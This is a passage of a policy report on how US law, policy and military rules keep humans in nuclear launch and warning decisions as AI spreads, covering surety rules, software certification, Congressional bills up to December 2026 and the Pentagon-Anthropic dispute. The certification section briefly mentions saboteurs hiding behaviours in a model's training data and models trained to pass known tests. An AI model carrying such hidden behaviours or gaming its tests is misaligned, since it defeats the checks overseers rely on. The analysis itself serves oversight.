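If the designers add an officer who watches the model and has 30 seconds to withdraw its conclusion, the officer is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The system would still breach the posture review, at least if "in the loop" has its usual Pentagon meaning. It might comply with the joint working paper, since an officer with a veto is "involved" and has some control. Britain and France have agreed only to this looser wording, although they may well apply a stricter standard in practice.

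A third version would require the officer to press a key before each conclusion goes to the President, but would show the officer the conclusion without the data behind it. This design meets the letter of every text in the table because a human is in the loop for the critical action, but nobody independently checks the conclusion. The promises require a person at certain points, but do not specify what that person must know or how long they must have to think.

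### What counts as a critical action?

None of the three governments defined "critical" when they made these promises. The word cannot cover every step a machine performs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. If all these steps needed a person's prior approval, the United States would have broken the promise on the day it made it. Officials must therefore have meant that software may process signals as long as a person judges the result, but they have not said when the person must step in.

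The problem is worse for software that selects information. A program might rank a thousand intelligence reports and give an analyst the top twenty. This is usually clerical work, but during a crisis the twenty-first report might contain the evidence that a rival's missile movements are only an exercise. Leaving it out could be a critical action, and nobody would know that until afterwards. A sensible rule would therefore classify tasks in advance by the worst plausible consequence of an error, and would require a person to check a sample of what the software discards. The present wording neither requires nor forbids either measure.

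The wording is similarly unclear about executing an order. If the President's command went to the missiles with no crews in between, the government might claim that the President was the human in the loop for everything that followed. The phrase "all actions" suggests that people should authorise the later steps too, but it does not specify how many people or which steps. Congress has since addressed this part of the process in Section 1638 of the annual defence law for 2025, which refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions.

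### The clause that disappeared in 2023

In February 2023, the US State Department tried to spread the joint promise to other countries by including it in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices that it hoped other governments would endorse. The clause called for keeping human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as the working paper. After consulting other governments, the State Department removed the clause from the revised declaration it issued in November.

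The United States does not seem to have published a full explanation for dropping the clause. The most likely reason is that it had rewritten the declaration for a wide group of states, most of which have no nuclear weapons. A clause on launch decisions would have applied to only a few signatories, and it could have started arguments about nuclear policy and put off governments that agreed with the rest. Dropping it changed little for the United States, Britain and France, because they had already made the same promise in 2022.

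That explanation is plausible but not fully satisfactory. In 2024, the United States, Britain and France endorsed the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint was also meant for a broad group of states, yet it contained almost exactly the words that had been removed from the declaration. Evidently, non-nuclear states would not necessarily object to them. The American endorsement shows that the Biden administration had not abandoned the principle, so the omission was more likely a diplomatic choice about one document than a change in nuclear policy.

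### What an unverified promise is worth

These statements are political promises. No treaty obliges the three governments to keep them, and no inspector can check whether they do. A president could withdraw the American promise at any time, or keep repeating it while changing the software in ways that break it. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

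Verification would be difficult even if they wanted it. Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but they would need access to some of a state's most secret rooms and software to learn whether a warning officer really approves each assessment. A government could also show them one version of the software and install another the next day. Much of what the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* includes among measures less formal than arms control is easier to check. Other countries find out fairly quickly if nobody answers a crisis hotline or a missile flies without advance notice, but they might never find out that a rival had removed a person from its warning system.

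Sceptics can also point out that the three governments presented the promise as a continuation of existing policy, so they gave up nothing they were known to want. Their own working paper also gives a reason to doubt statements of this kind. In it, they reaffirm a January 2022 declaration by the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the same paragraph, they accuse Russia, which had joined that declaration, of "reckless nuclear actions" during its invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022.

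Even so, a public promise can restrain a government that has to explain itself. If a newspaper revealed that an American warning system sent its conclusions to the President without human approval, the administration could not defend this as a technical detail. Legislators could quote its promise back to it, and an officer who objected to the design beforehand could cite official policy instead of a personal worry. Secrecy weakens this restraint, so the promise will work better where legislators and auditors have access to classified programmes.

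The American promise has also outlasted the administration that made it. It has been renewed only once, but that renewal makes it less likely that the promise was just one administration's talking point.

Political statements also sometimes lead to firmer agreements. Reagan and Gorbachev's original declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war had no means of verification either. According to the Arms Control Association, Gorbachev later argued that a genuine effort to reduce arsenals followed logically from it. Treaties with inspections came in 1987 and 1991, but both leaders had other reasons to want them, so it is hard to know how much the declaration contributed.

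The Arms Control Association has proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a binding declaration on human control and agree on practices for limiting the risks of AI. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts convened by the Vatican issued the Rome Declaration, which called for a treaty banning the "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear operations. "Reckless" would need a definition, as "critical" does. Without waiting for a treaty, the three governments could publish a list of the tasks they consider critical and the point at which a person must approve each one. They could do this in general terms, without revealing how their warning systems work, and their legislatures would then have something specific to check.

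## Which military rules and procedures keep people in the launch chain?

A promise to keep a human in the loop affects a missile crew or a software engineer only when it becomes an order they must follow. The US armed forces had such orders long before 2022, under what they call nuclear surety, the safety, security and control rules that guard against accidental or unauthorised use. The published rules are strictest for the weapons and much looser for the warnings and advice that reach the President.

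### Two people, both screened

The two-person rule is meant to stop one disloyal, unstable or careless person from misusing a weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applies it through "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or a critical component. Both members of a team must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised act promptly, and must step in to stop it. A lone person's opportunity to tamper counts as a violation, even if no tampering occurs. The guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside. Teams may depart from the rule in a real emergency but not in an exercise. Service members who break the rule commit an offence under military law.

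Screening is meant to keep unreliable people out of those teams. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, officials investigate a candidate's background, assess their medical fitness, review their personnel file and qualifications, and interview them. Supervisors continue to evaluate those who pass and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

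Under the two-person rule, a program could not serve as the second person, because both must be individuals whom the Air Force has certified as reliable. But software could still weaken the rule, which provides protection because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same crime. If both rely on the same wrong assessment from the software, the second person adds little protection.

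Nobody screens the President in this way, so the rules test the people who carry out a launch decision much more thoroughly than the person who makes it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to join a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. The President's exemption can reasonably be defended on the grounds that voters choose the President and that giving officers or doctors the power to disqualify one would undermine civilian control.

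### Codes and locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. It guards against thieves and against units that have a weapon but no permission to use it. For missiles in silos and submarines, however, technicians unlock these links before fitting the warheads, according to War on the Rocks, so those missiles depend instead on codes sent from outside. According to the Department of Defense, the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all need such a code, which they receive once the President has authorised a strike. A rebellious crew would therefore lack the code it needed to launch.

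The warhead has its own switches, called stronglinks, which block electricity from the parts that would set it off. Modern safety rules require two. One lets current through only when it receives a unique pattern of long and short pulses that represents human intent. Designers are not allowed to store that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other lets current through when the weapon senses the motion it should experience on its way to a target. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce either pattern.

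Authentication guards against forged orders. The President must use the code card, so an AI imitation of the President's voice would not be enough. Submarine crews also check that a value in the launch message matches, bit for bit, a sealed authenticator that two people control on board, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. Until October 1997, a message that passed such checks and made sense in context was enough for the captain to begin preparing to launch.

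These measures verify that an order is genuine, but not that the President had a good reason to give it. If software falsely reports an attack and the President orders a launch in response, the codes will still match and the locks will still open.

### The four surety standards

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards for these safeguards. They must prevent:

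1. a nuclear explosion from a weapon that is in an accident or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate arming, launch or release, except under emergency war orders or on the direction of a competent authority;
3. accidental arming, launch or release;
4. unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to a weapon's loss or unauthorised use.

The old fourth standard required only adequate security. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and the department explained that its new systems depend more on digital technology. The new wording could cover tampering with an AI model as well as physical intrusion. But the change takes effect only after the department and the services rewrite their more detailed rules.

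The Pentagon shares control of surety with the Energy Department, which designs and builds the warheads. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) commits the two departments to "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility". A defence secretary who wanted to relax the rules for warheads would therefore have to deal with the energy secretary.

A launch ordered by the President in response to a false warning would not breach any of the four standards, because the President is a competent authority. The Pentagon's separate directive on nuclear command and control is classified, so the public cannot tell whether it sets a comparable standard for warning software.

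In the National Defense Authorization Act for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the warning network. The fail-safe review, as it is usually called, was modeled on one that began in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Congress wanted recommendations for reducing the risk of nuclear use through accident, misinterpretation, miscalculation or cyberattack. Those risks would include a false warning that everyone believes. The government does not appear to have published the findings, so voters cannot judge whether the reviewers looked closely at AI or whether the Pentagon followed their advice.

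### How the Air Force certifies nuclear software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) is the clearest public account of what human control means to an engineer. It mainly covers "critical signals", the messages that ready, launch or release a weapon, or make it safe again. Each signal must originate with human intent, which the manual defines as the action of an authorised person.

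Before software can send the final, irreversible signal to launch or release, it must receive two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. It may then send that signal automatically. For example, an operator might consent to "prearming", the first reversible step, and then enter an authorisation code. A single human action must be enough to cancel, and the software must prioritise commands that make the weapon safe over every other message.

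The Air Force also tells designers to avoid systems in which a person must act to *prevent* a critical signal. Its example is a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator flips a switch. The manual's advice against this human-on-the-loop design is worded more plainly than any of the three governments' promises.

Some requirements guard against random errors. The codes for different commands must differ enough that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid command into another, and no code may consist only of zeros. The false alarms of June 1980, which began with zero-filled test messages, are a good reason for such rules.

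For the most sensitive software, the Air Force can require a "nuclear safety cross-check analysis", which works roughly as follows:

1. A verification team from a different company or government organisation takes on the job. It must be independent of the developers in its management, money and technical work.
2. The team writes its own requirements and tests, which look for sabotage as well as honest mistakes. It may not tell the developers how it tests.
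3. It examines the source code, which must be intelligible and easy to audit.
4. It rebuilds the program from that source code and compares the result, bit for bit, with what the developers delivered.
5. It reports directly to the nuclear branch of the Air Force Safety Center, and names the person who performed each check.

Developers must wait at least three years before hiring former team members to work on the same program. They must also buy the tools that translate their code without revealing the link to nuclear weapons, so that a supplier cannot plant something malicious.

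These procedures provide much of the accountability that GAO auditors found missing at NORAD. A named programme manager is "ultimately responsible" for meeting the requirements, and investigators could find out who approved what. The manager can request a deviation from any requirement, but must do so formally.

The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon. It exempts software that plans aircraft missions, on the grounds that the operator expresses human intent by entering the targeting data. An AI tool could therefore propose a target and a route without going through this certification, provided that a person typed in the result, even if that person knew very little about why the tool chose the target.

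In 2025 the Air Force gathered more than 80 experts for three days to rewrite the manual. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the division, promised programme offices that his staff would help them meet the standards "without slowing you down". The Air Force expected to publish the new edition that year, but in July 2026 it was still offering the old one.

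### Why a learned model is hard to certify

The Air Force's methods assume that people wrote the program and that other people can read it, but a learned model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training. Those numbers would still need certification, because the manual treats parameters and data files that affect a weapon's operation as software.

| What the Air Force checks | Ordinary program | Learned model |
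|---|---|---|
| Auditors can understand the source code | They read the instructions | They can read the code but cannot translate the numbers into reasons |
| Tests have run every statement | This shows that no unused code is hiding in the program | One input may run nearly every statement, so passing reveals little |
| The program does what it should and nothing else | Reviewers trace each function to a requirement | Training examples do not list every behaviour, and a saboteur could hide one among them |
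| An update has not broken anything | Testers concentrate on the parts affected by the change | Retraining may alter nearly all the numbers |
| The program does not modify itself | Designers lock the memory | Developers can freeze the model and meet this requirement |

Engineers can test a model statistically instead. Suppose that the Air Force would tolerate a dangerous error in one case out of a million, the same limit that the Department of Defense sets for the chance that a warhead will detonate in an accident. If a model passes *n* independent tests without an error, the Air Force can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p* when

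(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

A one-in-a-million limit requires about three million tests, which is manageable because a computer running one test per second would finish in five weeks. But the result applies only to cases like those tested, and tests involving nuclear attacks would have to be simulations. The Pentagon's limit for accidental detonation in normal conditions is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, which requires three billion tests by the same calculation.

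Commercial language models would be particularly hard to approve under the manual, which prohibits off-the-shelf software unless the source code is available and the developer has fully reviewed it. AI companies rarely hand over everything that went into a model, and it would be impractical to hide the customer's identity from a company that runs a model for the Pentagon. The secrecy around tests would matter even more for AI than for ordinary code, because developers who know the questions can train a model to pass.

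Machine learning could still be used safely near a nuclear weapon if engineers keep the model away from the critical signals or let a simple certified program reject its output. The Department of the Air Force already has lighter verification rules for some navigation data that can only block a launch. It also accepts that a component has no safety effect on an encrypted signal if it passes the signal on without interpreting it and cannot meaningfully alter it. That might allow AI to route messages, although losing a command to make a weapon safe would be dangerous.

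The manual's treatment of navigation is a good precedent for warning systems. If a weapon uses two independent navigation sources that work on different principles, each source may need less scrutiny, but the software that combines them would most likely need the full cross-check. By the same logic, a model that merges satellite and radar warnings should get the strictest review, because an error there defeats dual phenomenology. The manual does not require this review for the warning network.

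### The directive on autonomous weapons

Outside the surety programme, the main Pentagon rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this standard has lacked a clear definition. Officials have generally defended the flexibility by arguing that a missile defence battery and a bomber need different kinds of supervision. The standard is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, since a commander might exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on.

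The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The reviewers include the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider, among other things, whether testing shows that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions and whether operators can stop it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A Senate committee has proposed putting the review process into law.

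The directive does not list nuclear weapons among its exclusions, but it would affect few of the AI uses under discussion. A ballistic missile flies to a target that people chose, so it is not autonomous in the directive's sense. Warning models and planning tools are not weapons. The directive would apply to a nuclear-armed drone that picked its own targets, or to Lowther and McGiffin's automatic retaliation system, but the promise to keep a human in the loop is already stricter in both cases.

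On 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, whether the rules were keeping up with the growth of autonomous weapons. The budget request for one group that develops them had risen from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to a column in The Cipher Brief. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from fighting Iran, and said he expected the policy to change more often in future. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revision since.

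One of Michael's examples was a space-based interceptor that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Reagan's officials faced the same shortage of time with Star Wars. Michael has a good argument that different weapons carry different risks, and defensive weapons aimed at targets with no people aboard are among the easier cases. But an interceptor that fires by mistake at a peaceful space launch could look like the start of a war, so an updated directive ought to consider how a nuclear-armed rival would interpret an error.

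### A prohibition that agencies could not waive

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security agencies. According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), it prohibited some uses and required risk management for others considered "high impact". Agencies could not waive the prohibitions, but they could obtain a yearly waiver from the risk rules if, for instance, those rules would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

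One prohibition in the framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. This repeated the promise in the 2022 posture review but was stronger, because it instructed officials and made no exception for urgent need. Neither document defined "critical". The framework also allowed intelligence reports based solely on AI output, as long as readers received a sufficient warning. During a crisis, such a report on an enemy's intentions might well influence a president, and a warning offers less protection than having an analyst check the evidence.

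The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the framework mostly let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce risks and provided no independent oversight. Only the executive branch could enforce it, and any later president could withdraw it.

It is unclear whether the framework is still in force. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and told officials to review the policies that followed from it. His administration does not seem to have announced what happened to the framework. The national report of May 2026 still includes the principle, but if the framework has lapsed, an official who wants an exception no longer faces a written ban on exceptions.

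### Speed and testing

By contrast, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 puts speed ahead of caution. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes its judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not quite do what people intend. The strategy calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said would target "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities".

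The case for speed is reasonable for software that writes maintenance schedules, where mistakes do little harm and delay also causes problems. It is much weaker for nuclear command, where the harm from a rare error could outweigh the benefit of all the time saved. The strategy is a general policy, and there is no public evidence that the board has taken any action on the surety rules. Its power to do so would also be limited, because those rules rest partly on a presidential directive. The safety checks on warning or planning tools have less protection, because the tools could count as ordinary software and the checks as barriers.

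The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is also losing resources. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would report on whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The 2027 budget request would reduce its funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress may not accept the cut. Meanwhile, the Senate committee's proposal would give the office more autonomous weapons to test.

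Certification of nuclear weapon software would continue, because the Air Force Safety Center oversees it separately. The cut would affect warning and decision-support tools more, because they fall largely outside the surety manual and depend more on general testing. Those are also the tools commanders most want AI to improve.

### When a supplier sets limits

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, raised the question of whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its software. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which required the armed forces to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged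 the decision in court.

The Washington Post reported that the argument included a hypothetical nuclear attack. According to a defence official, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a ballistic missile heading for the United States. The official described the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

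Without a recording, outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. The Pentagon had reason to worry if the official's version is accurate, because nobody should have to phone a supplier half an hour before impact. If Anthropic's version is accurate, the example had little to do with the disagreement. It is also unclear what a language model would add, since missile defences already use specialised software to track targets and guide interceptors.

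Michael made a broader case to senators in May. He said that Anthropic had questioned whether the military had used its software properly in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Democratic accountability also supports his position, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but have no say over a company's terms of service, which the company could rewrite after a change of owner.

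Anthropic's position also has merit. The maker of a model knows a good deal about how it fails, and people would rightly blame a company that sold software for a task it believed the software could not do safely. The contractor defence in *Boyle* gives companies a reason to warn the government but no reason to refuse it. Refusing costs money, so a refusal is a somewhat more credible sign of real concern. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, objected on practical grounds, asking why the Pentagon would pick a fight with a company whose products all the services were using.

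Parts of the government then seemed to disagree. According to news reports summarised in The Cipher Brief, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, overruled the Pentagon's designation for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence. The revised contract dropped the "any lawful use" wording and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data. At least one security agency could evidently accept a supplier's limits, but the reported compromise concerned surveillance and did not settle the question of weapons.

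A supplier's refusal would be a weak safeguard for nuclear command, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. A rule allowing "any lawful use" is better in principle, since elected legislators decide what is lawful. But it restrains the Pentagon only where a law exists, and most of the rules that keep people in the launch chain are policies that the executive branch wrote and can change by itself.

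## What has Congress required, and what can it enforce?

The main American law on AI and nuclear launch states a policy but does not prohibit anything. Members of both parties have been trying since 2023 to turn that policy into a prohibition. The House approved one in 2024 but lost it in negotiations, and as of December 2026 another is in an unfinished defence bill. The Pentagon wants to use AI for every lawful purpose, so its options depend partly on what Congress has made unlawful.

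### From a ban to a statement of policy

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which did not become law, would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for a launch. It defined that term as human control over the targets and the time, place and manner of use.

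The House included a similar ban in its draft of the defence law for 2025, as Section 1627 of H.R. 8070. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that supported the ban, describes it as a bipartisan measure against using federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control. Negotiators dropped the ban when they merged the House and Senate bills, and the law President Biden signed in December 2024 contains Section 1638 instead.

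Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA* begins with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion. Congress welcomes AI that could protect communications and warning networks, make planning more efficient or model how weapons in the stockpile behave, and urges "particular care" about the risks. It then declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by undermining the way weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions. A positive human action is a deliberate step that a person must take for the order to proceed.

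The "should not" in Section 1638 is much weaker than a ban on spending. Under federal spending law, an official who knowingly pays for something Congress has refused to fund can go to prison for up to two years, although nobody appears ever to have been convicted. An official who ignores Section 1638 has only departed from a policy. The section sets no penalty, puts nobody in charge and requires no report. It also leaves the Pentagon to judge whether the software it wants would "compromise" anything.

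Section 1638 also covers less than the ban would have. The ban would have required human control of the launch itself, whereas Section 1638 requires human action in executing a decision and assumes that a president has made one. It also omits the 2023 bill's limit on choosing targets. It mentions warning networks only as a place where AI could help, even though a false warning is the most likely way for software to cause a launch.

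The weaker text has some advantages. It covers authentication and the operation of the weapons, which the ban did not mention. It will also outlast any president's policy unless Congress repeals it. The ban, as FCNL describes it, also had a gap because it restricted spending on *launching* weapons. A contractor might have legally built and tested an automatic launch system, since the ban would have applied only when the system was used to launch missiles. Pentagon lawyers would probably have refused to approve a system that nobody could lawfully use, so the ban would still have been worth having. FCNL called the compromise "a positive step" but wanted Congress to do more.

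### Notice of waivers

Congress has been more willing to ask for information than to impose bans. The defence law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Before that, the Pentagon could waive the review without Congress necessarily finding out.

Having to notify Congress makes a waiver politically riskier, because the official who signs it knows that a hostile committee may read it. But the waiver does not need Congress's approval, and the weapon may already be in use by the time members object. The rule also does little to constrain AI in nuclear command. The Pentagon needs no waiver to install a model that analyses warning data or drafts strike options, because such a model is not a weapon.

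### The ban in the Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, when it approved its draft of the defence law for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it also wanted a new combatant command for drones.

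The nuclear ban is part of a wider set of rules on the use of force. Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene, stop them and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A learned model's logic is hard to record, but engineers could still record the minimum an inquiry would need: which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it recommended and what the operator saw.

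The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could provide the kind of records that NORAD lacked in 1980, provided people report their mistakes and it covers warning systems. It might not cover them, because the committee's rules are mostly about weapons.

The word "decision" limits the nuclear ban. A system that detected an attack and fired in response would be illegal, but a model that gave the President a false warning of incoming missiles would be legal because the President would still decide whether to fire. The ban might not even prevent the Pentagon from replacing launch crews with software. The Pentagon could argue that software that fired the missiles on the President's order was carrying out a decision rather than making one. Section 1638 would be a better basis for objecting, but it is only a statement of policy.

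The committee also left out the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in her own bill on 2 June. The omission is significant because a president choosing from the black book in a crisis relies on targets that planners picked long before. If a model had proposed those targets and a tired planner had approved them, the President would be choosing between options that nobody had considered carefully.

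The omission can be defended because planning is slow in peacetime, people can check the results, and better software might find a way to destroy a bunker with fewer civilian deaths, one of the benefits Congress mentions in Section 1638. A complete ban could also cover harmless tools, such as a program that finds duplicate entries in a target list. Requiring that a named planner be able to justify every target without referring to the software would address most of the danger and keep most of the benefit.

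| Text | What it covers | Legal force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | Launching nuclear weapons, or selecting their targets, without meaningful human control | Ban on spending | Not enacted |
| House Section 1627, 2024 | Launching them without such control | Ban on spending | Passed the House; negotiators dropped it |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI that compromises safeguards, including human action in executing an order | Statement of policy | Law |
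| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | AI for nuclear targeting | Prohibition | Introduced |
| Senate committee's text, June 2026 | AI for any decision to launch or detonate | Prohibition | Under negotiation in December 2026 |

None of these texts requires a person to approve the warning before it reaches the President. Only the executive branch has promised that.

### Whose rules the committee chose

Gillibrand's bill was one of several that Democrats introduced within a few weeks. Senator Mark Kelly followed on 4 June with *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force. He worked on it with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced another bill on 8 June. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the panel that writes the Pentagon's budget. The committee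 finished its draft on 10 June, and its Republican majority accepted most of Coons and Reed's text and substantial parts of Kelly's.

Coons and Reed were less specific than the other Democrats about protecting Americans from surveillance. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had criticised the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, had her own proposal. Coons and Reed may have narrowed their text to win Republican votes, and doing so gave up little on nuclear command.

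Senator Adam Schiff made the most direct attempt to close the responsibility gap. His *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a "designated commander" to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed to it. Records would have to include the commander's name and the human operators' actions. An unmanned weapon that lost contact with its base could not attack targets that nobody had selected. The Pentagon would also have to make its weapons understandable to its own staff, as far as possible, by using technology they can audit.

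Schiff's idea works well for a drone squadron but badly for a nuclear launch. He defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with authority over the weapon, and gives that officer the final say over its use. In a nuclear launch the final say belongs to the President, who is not a commissioned officer. If Congress applied the rule to nuclear weapons unchanged, the head of STRATCOM would have to answer for the President's decision and would become one of Elish's crumple zones. The rule would work better if it made one officer accountable only for the warning software and another only for the planning software.

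The House took less interest in restrictions. Its bill would set up a programme, similar to the Senate's repository, to identify, track, analyse and fix problems with the Pentagon's AI. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, it would also create a framework for deploying AI models faster. MeriTalk's account does not mention a nuclear ban. Some form of incident reporting has a good chance of surviving the negotiations because both chambers want it, but the House would have to agree to the ban, which it may not have voted for.

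### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The full Senate has never voted on the committee's text. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate bill, when a vote to begin received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not to AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

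Staff began merging the House bill with the committee's draft in September. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, judged that the bill would probably still pass once negotiators had removed or changed various partisan House provisions. Its list of the main disputes includes spending, Iran, share buybacks by defence companies and the Pentagon's new name, but not nuclear AI. This is mildly encouraging, but the House ban of 2024 also had support from both parties and was dropped at this stage.

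On 3 December John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, took the first procedural step towards a large bill that could combine the defence law with temporary funding for the government, whose current funding runs out on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) quotes him as saying that the defence law had "come together" well enough to pass if it could be attached to another bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), however, reported that some key legislators feared the annual law would fail for the first time in decades. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether President Trump would sign a compromise.

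If the bill isn't enacted before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it and its nuclear ban will expire. Democrats would have to start again, but from a stronger position. Reed, who co-wrote the ban, would normally become chairman of the Senate committee and control the first draft. Gillibrand's targeting ban would also have a better chance. Committee chairs also decide which hearings to hold and can usually issue subpoenas. Democrats have promised "intense oversight" of Pentagon contracts and investments from the first two years of the Trump administration, which could well include AI contracts.

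The President can still veto the bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did in Trump's first term after he vetoed the defence law for 2021. He would have some trouble justifying a veto over the nuclear ban, because his administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". But the ban is part of a bill of more than $1 trillion, so he could easily give another reason.

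On 3 December the Pentagon set milestones for establishing its new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, even though support for the command in the defence bill looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Money, questions and jobs

Congress's strongest power over the armed forces is its control of money. It can ban spending on something or withhold money until officials do what it wants. The committee's draft, U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), contains many examples of both. One section would withhold some money until the Pentagon reports on its plans for buying airborne command posts, which are part of NC3. Two others would limit the travel money of Emil Michael, the under secretary who wants Directive 3000.09 updated. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*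 that the Senate's version contains many such travel restrictions, which last until officials meet set objectives.

These measures suit AI rather well, though they look petty, because members of Congress can use them without understanding the software. Congress could, for example, withhold a tenth of the budget for a warning upgrade until the head of STRATCOM certifies in writing that a person approves every attack assessment before it goes to the President. Members would need to know only who signed the certificate and whom to call back if it turned out to be false.

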